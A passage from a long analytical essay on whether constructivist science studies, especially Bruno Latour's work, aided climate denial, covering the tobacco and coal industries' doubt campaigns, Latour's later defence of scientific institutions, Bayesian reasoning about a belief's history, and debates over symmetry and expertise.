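Climate denialists may have taken their arguments from constructivists, but internal papers from their campaign, now public, show that its planners wanted scientists. The Information Council for the Environment decided to "use a spokesman from the scientific community". Western Fuels, an association of coal suppliers and coal-fired utilities, looked for sceptical scientists, found the same ones as the Council and paid for a newsletter that one of them edited. It also spent $250,000 on a film about the benefits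 of carbon dioxide. A sociologist who explained that facts are constructed would have been little use to either group, because their advertisements depended on readers who trusted scientists.

### The appeal to "sound science"

Denialists usually presented themselves as defenders of science. In a 2003 speech suggesting that global warming was a hoax, Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma promised to make decisions "not on a political agenda, but on sound science". That year the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, legally challenged the publication of a federal report on climate change. Demeritt quotes its argument that "hypotheses must be verified by observed data before they can be regarded as facts".

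If governments followed this rule, they could never act on a forecast, because nobody can observe the temperature of 2050 in advance. The rule also leaves out the kind of judgement that went into the hockey stick, or into deciding whether natural and synthetic TRF were the same substance. Constructivists had spent decades arguing that scientists do not and cannot follow such a rule. Demeritt considers the picture of science behind such appeals simplistic, and notes that Sokal's attack on science studies relied on a similarly idealised picture.

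The advertisements of 1991 relied on the same picture. The campaign's planners wanted to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". They meant "theory" in the everyday sense of a guess, although the wording resembles *Laboratory Life*. In one advertisement they told readers that Minneapolis had become colder, and that such facts did not fit the theory. An article in *Science* answered that Minneapolis had not become colder, and that its temperature would prove very little about the world's in any case.

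In 1998 the organisers of a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, the international agreement to cut greenhouse gas emissions, sent scientists a summary of the evidence that looked like an article from the journal of the National Academy of Sciences. No journal had reviewed it, and many people called the Academy thinking it had taken a position against the theory of global warming. The organisers also enclosed a newspaper article entitled "Science Has Spoken". More than 15,000 people signed, but very few were climate experts, and critics managed to add the pop singer Geri Halliwell to the list with a false doctorate. Copying the layout of a scientific journal relies on readers' respect for such journals.

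Denialists did use hidden motives to explain their opponents' beliefs, like the critics Latour describes. Inhofe thought that environmentalists cared about politics and power, and that some believers in global warming were motivated by money. The atmospheric scientist Richard Lindzen suggested that John Houghton, a leader of the IPCC, had a religious need to oppose materialism. Houghton had written that Christian values informed his views on the environment. Lahsen adds that Lindzen had once told a journalist that his own scepticism was partly "theological", but Lindzen did not treat this as a reason to discount that scepticism. Like the sociologists before Bloor, Lindzen and Inhofe looked for the social causes of a belief only when they thought it was wrong.

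This picture of science may also explain some denial among the general public. In *Climate change denial and beliefs about science*, Kovaka (2019) discusses Americans who say they are on the side of science but reject what they know most climate scientists accept. She proposes that they have serious misconceptions about what scientific inquiry ought to look like. If she is right, a good constructivist account of how researchers establish facts might help them, because they would no longer be shocked to find human judgement in climate science.

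Latour did have a point. Demeritt admits that sceptics became as good as science studies scholars at finding the contestable steps behind the hockey stick graph. David Legates, a geographer who testified to Inhofe's committee in 2003, objected to how Mann had constructed the average for the hemisphere, and said that scientists must address the problem before anyone took the curve as fact. A constructivist could have picked out the same step, but Legates treated it as a defect in this graph, whereas a constructivist would expect to find such steps behind any graph, including the sceptics' own. Luntz's memo was even further from constructivism, since he argued only that the science was uncertain.

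### Tobacco

The method Luntz recommended is also older than constructivism. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced it to the American tobacco industry. In December 1953, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, the heads of the big tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. They paid for research and told the public that scientists still disagreed, so they did not need to prove that smoking was safe. In 1969 a tobacco executive wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". Bloor set out the strong programme in 1976, and *Laboratory Life* followed in 1979.

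Some of the same people later turned to the climate. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, ran a research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds from the late 1970s. He helped found the Marshall Institute in 1984, and in 1998 he signed the letter that accompanied the petition against Kyoto. Buttel had used the institute's report in 1990, so at least one constructivist relied on people with experience of the tobacco campaign. Denialists may still have borrowed from constructivists later, but the industry's early start shows that they did not need to.

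### Can anyone show influence?

Some defenders of STS deny any connection between the field and science denial. Sergio Sismondo, the editor of the journal *Social Studies of Science*, wrote in 2017 that his field's debates about expertise were "oddly irrelevant" to the political rejection of experts. His example was "pizzagate", the conspiracy theory that leading Democrats ran a child abuse ring from a Washington pizzeria, which he thought had nothing in common with the stories STS scholars tell. Climate denial is a harder case for his argument than pizzagate, because some scholars in his field had doubted the same scientific findings as the oil companies.

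Aaron Hanlon argued in the *Washington Post* in 2018 that anyone who blames academics for the relativism of the populist right must demonstrate a causal link. Hansson considers this too strict and says that historians of ideas seldom prove such links. For example, they usually conclude that Arthur de Gobineau, a nineteenth-century writer on race, influenced later racists who knew his books and expressed similar ideas. Hansson adds that people generally assume that arguing for an opinion in public helps to spread it.

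The Gobineau example weakens Hansson's case, because those later racists knew Gobineau's books. Apart from Wildavsky, who was both theorist and denialist, Hansson does not show that the leading climate denialists knew the work of Barnes, Bloor, Buttel or Wynne. Similarity alone is weak evidence of influence when the tobacco industry is a nearer source. The cultural theorists who replied to him jokingly made the same point. They had long argued for a climate treaty much like the Paris Agreement of 2015, so by his standard they had influenced it.

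Constructivists could have helped denialists even if denialists took no arguments from them. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who work in STS, argued in 2002 that their field had made it harder to exclude anyone from a scientific debate. If expertise is only a status that society grants, even an ignorant or dishonest dissenter can prolong any dispute. Demeritt gives the petition against the Kyoto Protocol as an example, since being scientists did not in itself qualify the petitioners to judge climate research.

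Lahsen's history suggests that constructivists had little to do with this in the United States. Congress began opening federal decisions to outside participants with a 1946 law, and in the 1960s and 1970s campaigners and new environmental laws gave citizens and rival experts more of a say. Lobbyists therefore had plenty of ways to take part before many Americans had heard of STS. If constructivists weakened anyone's resistance, they more likely weakened that of their own students and colleagues, who might otherwise have defended climate scientists sooner. Hansson's search could hardly have detected this effect, because people do not usually leave a published record of arguments they decided not to make.

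## What did Latour propose instead, and did he give up constructivism?

Latour wanted critics to treat things as matters of concern, and to describe them together with whatever supports them and whomever they affect. He called this the "fair position", as an alternative to the fairy and fact positions, but said little about how to take it. He explained it mainly through the history of the word "thing", the Columbia shuttle accident and the writings of Alfred North Whitehead and Alan Turing.

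### Objects and assemblies

In several European languages, the word for "thing" is connected with a word for an assembly where people settled disputes. Icelanders still call their parliament the Althing. Latour took the etymology from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought of a thing as a "gathering" of everything that makes it what it is. On Latour's account, Heidegger granted this status to a handmade jug but considered a factory-made can of Coke a mere object. Latour called that prejudice, because he thought the products of science and industry had at least as many connections as a jug. He thought philosophers overlooked them because they kept choosing simple examples such as mugs and rocks.

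His main example was the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Until then, most people had taken the shuttle for granted as a machine that engineers fully understood. Afterwards, thousands of people searched for debris in the mud and rain, and investigators collected the pieces in a huge hall as evidence. Latour said that a matter of fact had suddenly become a matter of concern. The investigators' report, published after his lecture, supports him. The investigators found that a piece of insulating foam had damaged the wing at launch, but they held NASA's organisational culture equally responsible, so a description of the shuttle's parts alone would have been incomplete.

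At the same time, on another television channel, Latour watched the United Nations debate an attack on Iraq, which he saw as the opposite process. *Columbia* had gone from a settled object to a disputed one, while the diplomats were trying to settle a dispute and seemed unsure what kind of proof to give. The comparison is more awkward for him than he acknowledged, because inspectors later found no stockpiles of the weapons that the United States had described to the United Nations. An assembly can gather many participants around a falsehood, so Latour needed some way of telling a good assembly from a bad one.

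### Whitehead's sunset

In 1920 Alfred North Whitehead, a mathematician who became a philosopher, objected to what he called the "bifurcation of nature", the habit of dividing the world into what is really there, such as molecules and light waves, and what merely appears to people, such as the colour red. He thought the red glow of a sunset was as much a part of nature as the light waves scientists use to explain it.

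Latour thought that critics repeated this division when they added social context to a fact. They treated the fact as real, and its history and the people who cared about it as optional extras. Adding more context did not help, just as describing someone's enjoyment of a sunset will not make the red more real to a person who believes only in waves. He wanted critics to reject the division from the start and to regard a matter of fact as a matter of concern with most of its contents removed.

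Whitehead's argument does not take him that far. Anyone with normal sight sees red in a sunset, but nobody perceives the IPCC in a warm day. Latour also praised Whitehead for separating what exists from how anyone knows it, two questions that people confuse, yet Latour's own proposal confuses them. He told critics to find out how many participants a thing needs "to make it exist and to maintain its existence". Engineers and budgets did make *Columbia* exist. But researchers only used tree rings and calibrations to find out the hemisphere's medieval temperature, which existed without them. Latour's idea therefore fits a machine better than a hormone or a climate.

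### Why constructed things need care

Latour concluded that a constructed thing "is fragile and thus in great need of care and caution", whereas critics had usually taken the discovery that something was constructed as a reason to trust it less. A bridge is real even though engineers built it, but it may fall down if nobody inspects it. Similarly, a temperature record continues only while someone services the thermometers and keeps the archive. Latour wanted critics "to protect and to care", a phrase he associated with the feminist scholar Donna Haraway.

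Latour thought a fact would last longer if its defenders showed what supported it. This helps explain why he found it hard to call global warming a fact whether people like it or not. He compared such statements to the slogan that tells Americans to love their country or leave it, since someone who says either has stopped giving reasons.

Latour's last example was the 1950 paper in which Alan Turing asked whether machines can think. Turing was answering Ada Lovelace's objection, written a century earlier, that a machine can do only what people tell it to. He compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds resemble the small pile, since an idea put to them produces on average less than one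 idea in reply, but that a few turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could make a machine that did the same.

Latour took two lessons from this. The first is that critics should leave an object with more ideas attached to it than they found. The second is that people do not master what they make, so calling something constructed does not imply that its makers could have made it any way they liked. Turing's paper only weakly supports the second lesson. Turing admitted that machines often surprised him, but he blamed this largely on his own hurried calculations, so a more careful programmer would have been surprised less often.

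### A procedure for admitting new entities

Latour had already proposed a way to tell good assemblies from bad ones in *Politics of Nature* (published in French in 1999 and in English in 2004). In it, he objected to people who use the idea of nature to cut political arguments short. He compared the scientific expert to the philosopher in Plato's story, who leaves a cave, sees the real world and returns to tell the prisoners inside what is true, though they cannot check what he says. Latour wanted to replace this with a single "collective" of people and things, which would follow an agreed procedure to decide what else to admit. Scientists would speak for things that cannot speak, much as politicians speak for voters, and everyone else could doubt both.

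The procedure has four steps, and one of Latour's illustrations was the prion, the misfolded protein that causes mad cow disease. In the first step, which he called perplexity, researchers notice something that may exist and matter, and nobody may dismiss it for convenience. In the second, consultation, the collective finds out who can judge the claim. For prions, this would mean asking farmers and patients as well as biologists. In the third, the collective ranks the prion against everything it already lives with, and might ask how many herds it would slaughter to be safe. In the fourth, institution, the prion gets a settled place in textbooks and food laws, and people stop questioning whether it belongs there.

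The collective may also refuse to make room for something. Latour's example was the roughly 8,000 people who died on French roads each year. He said the French had in effect ranked fast driving above those lives. Those the collective excludes can appeal, and it has to consider them again later.

The last step would have given Latour an answer to Luntz, because a lobbyist who could offer only the old uncertainties would have no right to reopen a closed question. But the first step is easy to abuse. Opponents of climate policy could keep a collective perplexed for years with ten scientists and an advertising budget, and Latour gave no rule for recognising bad faith. He also put the ranking before the final acceptance of the thing as real, which suggests that a truth could be rejected because acting on it would be too expensive. His safeguard is the right of appeal, since people harmed by a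 disease will keep appealing.

### Latour's defence of climate science

From about 2010 until his death in October 2022, Latour put more weight on existing institutions. *An Inquiry into Modes of Existence* (2012) opens with a 2010 meeting in Paris, retold in a 2019 New Statesman profile, where Latour joined fifteen industrialists and a professor of climatology. One industrialist asked why they should believe the professor any more than the others. After a long pause, the professor replied that if people did not trust the institution of science, they were in serious trouble, and described the buoys, satellites and weather stations behind the findings, as well as the peer review and the remaining doubts. This surprised Latour, who did not think a researcher would have talked about trust in an institution five or ten years earlier.

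The introduction to *Modes of Existence* is titled "Trusting Institutions Again?". According to the Oasis Center's review, *Enquête sur les modes d'existence*, Latour acknowledged that he had been an activist in 1968 and now had a genuine respect for institutions.

In *Facing Gaia* (2015), Latour turned to the climate. Gaia is the British scientist James Lovelock's name for life on earth together with the air and soil that living things have transformed. Paulson (2018), in *The Critical Zone of Science and Politics*, reported that Latour compared it to a termite mound, which is dead but exists only because of the termites. Latour now stated the facts about warming quite directly. *The contradictions and dangers of Bruno Latour's conception of climate science* (Stamenkovic, 2019) is very hostile to him, but quotes him as calling the human origin of the threat probably the "best documented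 and most objectively developed" knowledge available for deciding how to act.

Latour also advised climate scientists to stop claiming that they had no interests and no standpoint. Denialists insisted that a true scientist must meet this impossible standard, so any sign of political involvement discredited them. If opponents accused them of engaging in politics, Latour said, they should answer "Yes, of course!" and say where they stood and on whose behalf they spoke. He was applying the idea of the scientist as spokesman, from *Politics of Nature*, to scientists under attack.

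In *Down to Earth* (2017) Latour proposed that climate denial, deregulation and rising inequality were connected. He thought a ruling elite was trying to escape the climate crisis while denying that it existed. This is close to the kind of explanation he had disliked in 2004, which attributes events to the hidden intentions of powerful people. Stamenkovic calls it conspiracist. That charge is fair given how broad Latour's claim is, although the coal industry's own papers document a campaign to mislead the public.

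Latour thought that people who no longer lived in a shared world would not accept shared facts, and he did not blame ordinary voters for being badly informed. He wrote that "facts remain robust only when they are supported by" things such as trustworthy institutions and fairly reliable media. The meaning of this sentence depends on whether "facts" includes assertions of fact. After Ava Kofman profiled Latour for the *New York Times Magazine* in 2018, Sokal complained to the newspaper about "muddying the distinction between facts and assertions of fact". *Alan Sokal writes* (Gelman, 2018) published the complaint. Assertions do need support, because people who distrust every newspaper and university will not accept them, but the temperature at which ice melts does not depend on the state of the media. Gelman found Latour's phrasing "a bit slippery", but thought that Latour's success must partly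 reflect gaps in what others had said about science.

### Did he recant?

Many people came to think that Latour had recanted. According to a Pocketmags news brief on his October 2017 interview with the journal *Science*, he acknowledged that social scientists' criticisms had created a basis for antiscientific thinking and paved the way for climate denial, and he now wanted to help rebuild trust in science. The brief only paraphrases him on this point, though readers who connect it with "the mistake I made" from 2004 will probably conclude that he had changed his mind. A notice on Latour's own website, *An interview in Science magazine about alternative facts and "science wars"* (2017), instead describes the Sokal affair as a tempest in a teapot and the conflict over climate denial as a real war, which implies that the situation had changed rather than Latour.

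Latour said so himself that month, when Paulson asked him about the irony of scientists turning to him for help. He answered that in *Laboratory Life* he had argued that science needs a lot of support to be objective, including journals, colleagues, instruments and money. "That hasn't changed," he said of his argument. He said people had taken it for debunking in 1979 because they imagined that science was true by itself, "like the Immaculate Conception". He admitted that he had wanted to knock scientists off their pedestal a little, because he was young. In *Facing Gaia* he made the same claim to scientist friends who thought he had stopped being a relativist. He told them that they were the ones who had changed, when attacks showed them how badly their philosophy of science protected them.

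*Bruno Latour, 1947–2022*, an obituary in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, supports this reading. It presents the target of his early work as the myth that people like Galileo and Newton described reality as it is because they were clever and free of prejudice. If that was the target, Latour did not need to retract anything when a climatologist talked about buoys and peer review.

*Has Latour Real-ly Unravelled the Real* (Lawson, 2020) traces the question of what is real through Latour's writings and concludes that he stayed loyal to *Laboratory Life*, in a less extreme form. Much of the evidence comes from *Pandora's Hope*, which Latour published in 1999, four years before he read about the Luntz memo, so it doesn't depend on his later memory of his own work. In the book, he recounts that a psychologist asked him whether he believed in reality, and he answered, "But of course".

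In that book Latour joined scientists in the Amazon who were studying whether the forest was advancing into the savanna or retreating from it. Forests there grow on clay and savannas on sand, and clay can break down into sand but sand cannot turn back into clay. The scientists took soil samples along a line from forest to savanna, arranged them by colour, made a chart and published a diagram. Latour found no single step at which soil turned into words. Each step used the result of the previous one, so a reader who doubted the diagram could in principle trace it back to the ground. He argued that this chain, rather than a resemblance between the diagram and the forest, connected the scientists' claims to the world. He was already giving a constructivist defence of a scientific finding, so he did not invent that defence out of embarrassment over denialists.

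*Pandora's Hope* also makes a claim that Latour's account of the soil diagram does not depend on. Latour described how Louis Pasteur showed that a living ferment turns sugar into lactic acid, and said that Pasteur had set up the experiment so that the ferment could act on its own. He then claimed that ferments had not existed before Pasteur. Lawson explains that Latour was using "substance" in a special sense, to mean whatever holds many separate effects together as one stable thing. Even so, milk went sour before Pasteur was born, so Latour made the same mistake here as with Ramses II and the bacillus.

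Latour therefore held two views that he seldom separated. The first, which he defended from 1979 until the end of his life, was that scientists cannot establish or preserve a fact without institutions and equipment. This view is compatible with ordinary realism, and climate scientists found it useful. He also sometimes wrote as if things do not exist until scientists establish them. He relied on this second view much less in the climate books, but he did not clearly withdraw it. He did not give up constructivism, but he became much more attached to scientific institutions, and readers who took the early books as attacks on those institutions could easily mistake this change for a recantation.

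### Can Latour say why denial is false?

Stamenkovic objects that Latour never resolved the contradiction between the two views. In *Facing Gaia*, Latour wrote that on this earth "objective" means only "robust enough to resist objections", and that scientists' authority is "fully political". Denialists also resist objections and have political allies, so Stamenkovic asks what reason is left for preferring the climatologists. He quotes Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of fossil fuels and capitalism, who made the same objection in 2018. Malm wrote that by Latour's reasoning the climate scientists "are not right" and have merely attracted more allies. He added that Latour had yet to explain what follows when denialists take control of the most powerful state in the world, as they had under Donald Trump.

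Latour's defenders reasonably reply that his allies include instruments, soil samples and ferments as well as people. A president can appoint officials and cut budgets, but this does not give him a network of buoys that records cooling. On this view, a denialist's claim is false because someone who traces it back finds that the evidence does not support it, as happened with the advertisement about Minneapolis.

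This reply is better than Malm allows, but it does not go far enough. In 1966 the false claim that TRF was not a peptide had enough support to mislead Schally. Latour could say that later work removed this support, but it did so because TRF had been a peptide all along, an explanation he and Woolgar ruled out in advance. Without that explanation, Latour can say that denial has weaker support than climate science and has lost many arguments, but he cannot say that it would still be false if it won.

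Stamenkovic overstates his case elsewhere. He argues that if climate change is a construct, the danger isn't real and nobody needs to act. This assumes that Latour always meant construction in the idealist sense. But Latour also called the record level of carbon dioxide a "state of affairs" that the chemist Charles Keeling had established through painstaking observation. Stamenkovic treats such passages as a strategy for appearing credible and labels the result "pseudo-profound bullshit", but they could equally be what Latour thought.

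He is more convincing about the advice to scientists. Latour believed that stating a fact about the climate already amounts to urging action, since anyone who announces that carbon dioxide has crossed a threshold is giving a warning. He thought denialists understood this and attacked the science to prevent the policy. Stamenkovic answers that politicians carried on as before even as the facts became better established. Luntz, however, had expected the facts to have the effect Latour described, which is why he told Republicans to keep the science in doubt. Latour and Stamenkovic can both be right, because an industry may attack the science for fear of a reaction that never comes.

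But even if a fact has obvious political consequences, people who disagree about politics still need a way to agree on it. Stamenkovic takes this argument from Hansson. If climatologists present themselves as "just one party", as Latour put it, they give their opponents an excuse to treat the temperature record as a party's opinion. Scientists can admit that they have employers, funders and political views without presenting themselves that way. The professor in Paris avoided it by pointing to buoys and peer review, which are reasons to believe a measurement whatever one thinks about carbon taxes.

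Malm also objected to Latour's claim that things act. If coal, oil and the climate are all agents, he thought, nobody in particular is to blame for the warming. Latour did blame people. In *Down to Earth* he accused the elites, and he spoke to Paulson about the responsibility of the rich and of his own generation. But his theory did not help him assign blame, because a list of everything that contributed to an outcome does not show which contributors could have chosen otherwise.

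### Concern and care

María Puig de la Bellacasa, a scholar of feminist theory and STS, thought concern was a good start but required too little of the critic. In a 2011 article on "matters of care", she argued that Latour had disregarded the critical side of care. A man can be concerned about his elderly mother and do nothing, whereas caring for her takes work and commits him to her interests. Puig de la Bellacasa wanted researchers to commit themselves in this way to neglected things and people.

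To see the difference, suppose the government in Taylor's unequal country calls a meeting about drought and invites the landlords, the climate modellers and the poorest villagers. A researcher could describe everyone's concerns accurately and still leave the landlords in charge. On Puig de la Bellacasa's approach, the researcher would also ask who does the work of feeding the village and whose needs the meeting is ignoring, and would then side with those people.

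Latour had answered part of this objection by telling critics to protect and care, and by insisting that nobody should limit the number of participants in advance. But including people does not commit anyone to helping them, so the objection holds against the 2004 essay. It is weaker against *Facing Gaia*, in which Latour took sides so firmly that he wrote of friends, enemies and war. Stamenkovic complains that he had come to treat anyone who did not share his philosophy as an enemy.

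Taking a side does not settle what is true, either. An opponent of climate policy may sincerely care about the coal miners who would lose their jobs, and do a lot to help them, but still be wrong about global temperatures.

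## Does it count against a critique that opponents of regulation can use it?

Suppose a sociologist writes that environmental groups took up global warming because it supported everything they already wanted, and a coal company quotes her in an advertisement. People could object to her work in three ways. They may think she has misdescribed the groups. They may accept her description but deny that the groups' motives are evidence of whether the climate is warming. Or they may think she should have foreseen the advertisement and written differently, even if every sentence was true. Someone who explains concern about AI risk by its funding could face the same objections.

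The advertisement does not show that her description is false, because the groups' motives do not depend on who quotes her. Rejecting her account because a coal company likes it would be as bad as rejecting a temperature record because environmentalists like it. Checking her sources would still be reasonable. Buttel and his colleagues took some of their doubts from a conservative think tank, and a reader who noticed this in 1990 had good reason to recheck their claims about the science.

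### When does a belief's history bear on its truth?

Whether critique should weaken a belief depends on how likely the facts it cites about the belief's origin would be if the belief were true, and how likely they would be if it were false. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns this comparison into a number. If T means that the claim is true, and E is what someone has learned about its history, then

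P(T given E) = P(E given T) × P(T) / [P(E given T) × P(T) + P(E given not-T) × P(not-T)]

These figures are invented to illustrate the rule. Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability of 0.3, then learns that people with a financial interest promoted it. If the probability that they would promote it is 0.8 whether the claim is true or false, the rule gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56), which is still 0.3. Any other probability of promotion would also cancel out, as long as it was the same in both cases.

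Suppose the reader learns instead that somebody suppressed results that contradicted the claim. A true claim usually has fewer such results to suppress, so let the probability of suppression be 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. The rule then gives a probability of 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.42), or 0.125, that the claim is true. Out of 1,000 such claims, 300 would be true and 700 false. Somebody would suppress contrary results for 60 of the true claims and 420 of the false ones, so 60 of the 480 claims with suppressed results, or one in eight, would be true.

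Many critics offer the kind of fact that leaves the probability at 0.3. A manufacturer of solar panels would like people to believe in global warming whether or not it was happening, so the manufacturer's enthusiasm is very weak evidence either way. Caudill (2020), in *Expertise in Political Contexts*, quotes a cruder version of this argument from the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. After reading a newspaper report about fraud in psychological research, Limbaugh concluded that science in general, including climate science, was "totally determined by money". The fraud was a good reason to doubt the psychologists who committed it, and perhaps others who used similar methods, but it was hardly any reason to doubt thermometer readings.

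Funding can also matter when it makes endorsements less independent. Suppose the reader arrived at 0.3 because ten institutes had endorsed the claim, and then discovers that one donor paid for all ten and told them what to say. She has one judgement, from somebody with an interest, rather than ten independent ones, so her confidence should fall back towards what it was before she heard of the institutes. The discovery does not make the claim false, and it should not affect someone whose confidence came from tree rings and ice cores.

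Suppression happened in the climate dispute too. Demeritt reports that White House officials demanded extensive changes to the Environmental Protection Agency's 2003 report on the state of the environment. The agency's scientists deleted almost everything about climate change rather than accept caveats they thought would create uncertainty where there was essentially none. The episode slightly supports the scientists, because officials had less reason to interfere if the evidence was on their side. But officials might also suppress weak evidence if they expected voters to believe it.

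### Captives of controversy

An explanation that follows the symmetry principle gives readers little reason to prefer either side, but people in the dispute may still use it to support their own. Scott, Richards and Martin (1990) described in *Captives of Controversy* how this happened to each of them.

Pam Scott studied a plan to import live foot-and-mouth virus into a new laboratory in Australia, which had kept the disease out. Farmers feared that an outbreak would close the export market for meat. The laboratory's supporters, mostly veterinary scientists and officials, called the farmers irrational. Scott had no stake in the dispute and meant to stay neutral, but she showed that the supporters' decisions had been partly political. Farmers' groups circulated her papers and invited her to speak, and a supporter of the laboratory called one of her papers a "mischievous beat-up".

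Brian Martin had a similar experience when he studied the dispute over adding fluoride to drinking water. He interviewed eleven leading supporters of fluoridation and six leading opponents, and sent them all a draft of his article. Five of the opponents sent comments. Only two supporters replied, one to say that he wanted nothing to do with the article and the other to ask Martin not to mention him. When Martin later wrote a book, all three opponents he approached commented on the manuscript, but only four of twelve supporters did.

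Evelleen Richards studied a claim by the chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron that large doses of vitamin C could control cancer. Cancer specialists at the Mayo Clinic had tested it in two trials, with negative results. Pauling's institute gave Richards an office and unrestricted use of its files, while the National Cancer Institute gave her an hour with a stand-in for its director. Cameron told her that he could have written her first paper himself. Charles Moertel, who had worked on the Mayo trials, admired her account of the case for vitamin C but condemned her account of orthodox cancer research, though she had used the same method for both. Richards later criticised a draft government report for its lack of symmetry, and admitted that by then she was taking part in the dispute.

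Scott and colleagues concluded from these cases that symmetry "almost always" helps the less credible side. When a scholar takes both sides' claims equally seriously, the less credible side gains and the orthodox side loses some of its advantage. The less credible side also has more reason to help the scholar, who then sees more of its documents. Richards noticed that this access could also hurt that side, because she could examine the motives of Pauling and Cameron much more closely than those of their opponents.

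Three cases and an earlier study of parapsychology are a small basis for saying "almost always". The explanation is still plausible, though, and it does not depend on constructivism, since any scholar who criticises both sides can expect a warmer response from the less credible one. Edward Groth, who was not a relativist, examined the scientific evidence on both sides of the fluoridation dispute in the early 1970s. Opponents of fluoridation eagerly gave him information and supporters tried to discredit him, until he gave up the subject.

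A symmetrical study can still contain facts that bear on the truth, but readers have to work out which ones do. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published both of the Mayo Clinic's negative trials and consistently refused papers by Pauling and Cameron. A good journal would refuse bad papers about a treatment that did not work, but a supporter of vitamin C could call the refusals suppression and lower the probability that the Mayo doctors were right. Nobody can estimate the probabilities needed for Bayes' rule here without reading the papers, and a sociologist who has left the papers' quality out of her explanation cannot supply those probabilities.

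### The tobacco company's defence

The side with less scientific credibility may have far more money. Ashmore (1996), in *Ending up on the Wrong Side*, considered a dying smoker who sues a tobacco company, claiming that it should have known the facts in the 1960s and put health warnings on its packets. A sociologist of science would say that it is naive to project later knowledge onto that decade, and the company's lawyers would welcome that argument. Ashmore saw the same difficulty in an inquiry into a space shuttle disaster, where the accusers say that the people in charge should have known how cold affected the shuttle's rubber seals. He asked whether sociologists should give up their radical view of knowledge for the sake of their politics, or could somehow keep both.

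Martin (1998) replied in *Captivity and Commitment* that the tobacco example fits the 1990 finding, since a tobacco company, however rich, has less scientific authority than a dying smoker. He also complained that several critics, including Collins and Wynne, had read the finding as advice to side with the weaker party, when he and his colleagues had only described what tends to happen.

Martin had met real cases like Ashmore's. In the 1980s he wrote about nuclear winter, the theory that a nuclear war would drastically cool the earth. Its supporters had more scientific authority, but its opponents included the US Department of Defense. A prominent critic welcomed his draft, and more than one supporter was hostile. He and Gabriele Bammer also studied repetition strain injury in Australia, where the people who considered it a real, work-related condition had better scientific standing. They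 had hoped to write a symmetrical analysis that would help those people, but decided that companies and governments trying to pay injured workers less were more likely to use it.

The smoker still has a good answer to the company. A court should judge the company by what people knew at the time, but somebody can investigate what they knew. The industry's response to the mouse experiments of 1953 is already on record, and a sociologist who studied the company as closely as Latour and Woolgar studied Guillemin's laboratory might find much more. The company's lawyers would like to quote a general statement that knowledge was uncertain in the 1960s, but a history of who had read about which experiments and what they did next would help them much less.

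So authors have some control over who can use their work, and this affects how responsible they are for its use. Nobody can prevent every misuse, but scholars of scientific disputes have had fair warning of the likely one since 1990. If the harm would be serious and adding a paragraph would reduce it, an author who leaves that paragraph out deserves some blame. In it, she could say how strong she thinks the evidence on each side is, which the symmetry principle allows.

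An example from Scott and colleagues suggests that such a paragraph can help. James Petersen and Gerald Markle studied laetrile, an alternative cancer treatment. They claimed to treat both sides symmetrically but took care to deny that the two had similar legitimacy. The orthodox side used the study, and the American Cancer Society drew on it for its list of unproven methods. Petersen and Markle also described laetrile's supporters as political and its opponents as scientific, so the denial alone may not explain who used their work. Scott and colleagues considered this use another kind of capture, and a reader who wanted a neutral study might agree, but at least the study did not help to sell laetrile.

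### Should sociologists defer to scientists?

The sociologist Constance Lever-Tracy wanted her colleagues to stop judging natural science altogether. In 2008 she reported that a search of mainstream sociology journals had found no articles about climate change. *Sociology Still Lagging on Climate Change* repeated the search for 2005 to 2010 and found only six titles or abstracts that mentioned the subject. She attributed the lack of articles partly to sociologists' old suspicion of explanations that rely on science and technology. She argued that sociologists were not competent to decide between climatologists and sceptics, so they had "no option but to accept" what accredited experts said about natural processes. They could then study the social causes and consequences of climate change. Otherwise, she thought, they would be irrelevant or effectively complicit with the fossil fuel companies.

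Grundmann and Stehr (2010), in *Climate change*, agreed that sociologists should take a larger part in the debate, but defended constructivism and the symmetry principle. They thought fear of helping sceptics had kept their colleagues away from climate science. If so, scholars were already choosing what to study on political grounds.

Lever-Tracy is right about competence. A sociologist who has not studied how the climate responds to carbon dioxide has no good reason to prefer her own estimate to the climatologists'. But the social research on fluoridation shows the danger of deferring too readily. Most social scientists who wrote about fluoridation before Martin assumed that the health authorities were right and hardly mentioned the scientific criticisms. They asked why opponents were so irrational, and some advised supporters on how to win local votes. They had gone from deferring on dental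 research to campaigning, even though the dispute was also about whether a government should treat people through their water supply, a question on which dentists have no special authority.

Grundmann and Stehr are right that a method should not depend on who might benefit from its results. A sociologist who uses symmetry on fluoridation but drops it for climate science because she dislikes oil companies gives readers a reason to distrust both studies. But Grundmann and Stehr went too far in also wanting social factors to explain the outcome of every scientific dispute. Burgus's colleagues accepted his structure for TRF partly because one modified sequence was active and five were not. A sociologist can defer to chemists about the sequence and still explain why the funding agencies lost patience when they did.

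### Can scholars justify expertise?

In 2017 Sismondo denied that STS had anything to do with the political rejection of experts. Harry Collins, Robert Evans and Martin Weinel replied that the field shared the very scepticism about experts that now dominated political debate, and that it should find a way to justify expertise, particularly scientific expertise. Caudill connects this argument to the "third wave" that Collins and Evans had proposed earlier. In the first wave, sociologists treated science as the highest form of knowledge. In the second, they described scientific truth as something that groups negotiate, and many concluded that the public should have more say in technical decisions. In the third, sociologists would study who has real expertise and distinguish it from the political rights that everyone has.

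Collins and Evans's distinction would have helped with Scott's laboratory by giving virologists and farmers separate parts of the question to answer. Virologists know more than farmers about how a virus might escape, but the farmers would be harmed by an outbreak, so they have as good a claim as anyone to decide how much risk is acceptable. Weinel's work on "counterfeit scientific controversies" suggests that a sociologist can sometimes tell a real dispute from a staged one without settling the science.

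The difficulty comes when people disagree about who the experts are. Pauling had a Nobel Prize but no training as a cancer specialist, and he thought the specialists had run their trials badly. A general defence of expertise can't settle whether he was right about the trials. Collins, Evans and Weinel can tell the public whom to ask, but somebody who knows how to run a clinical trial still has to examine them.

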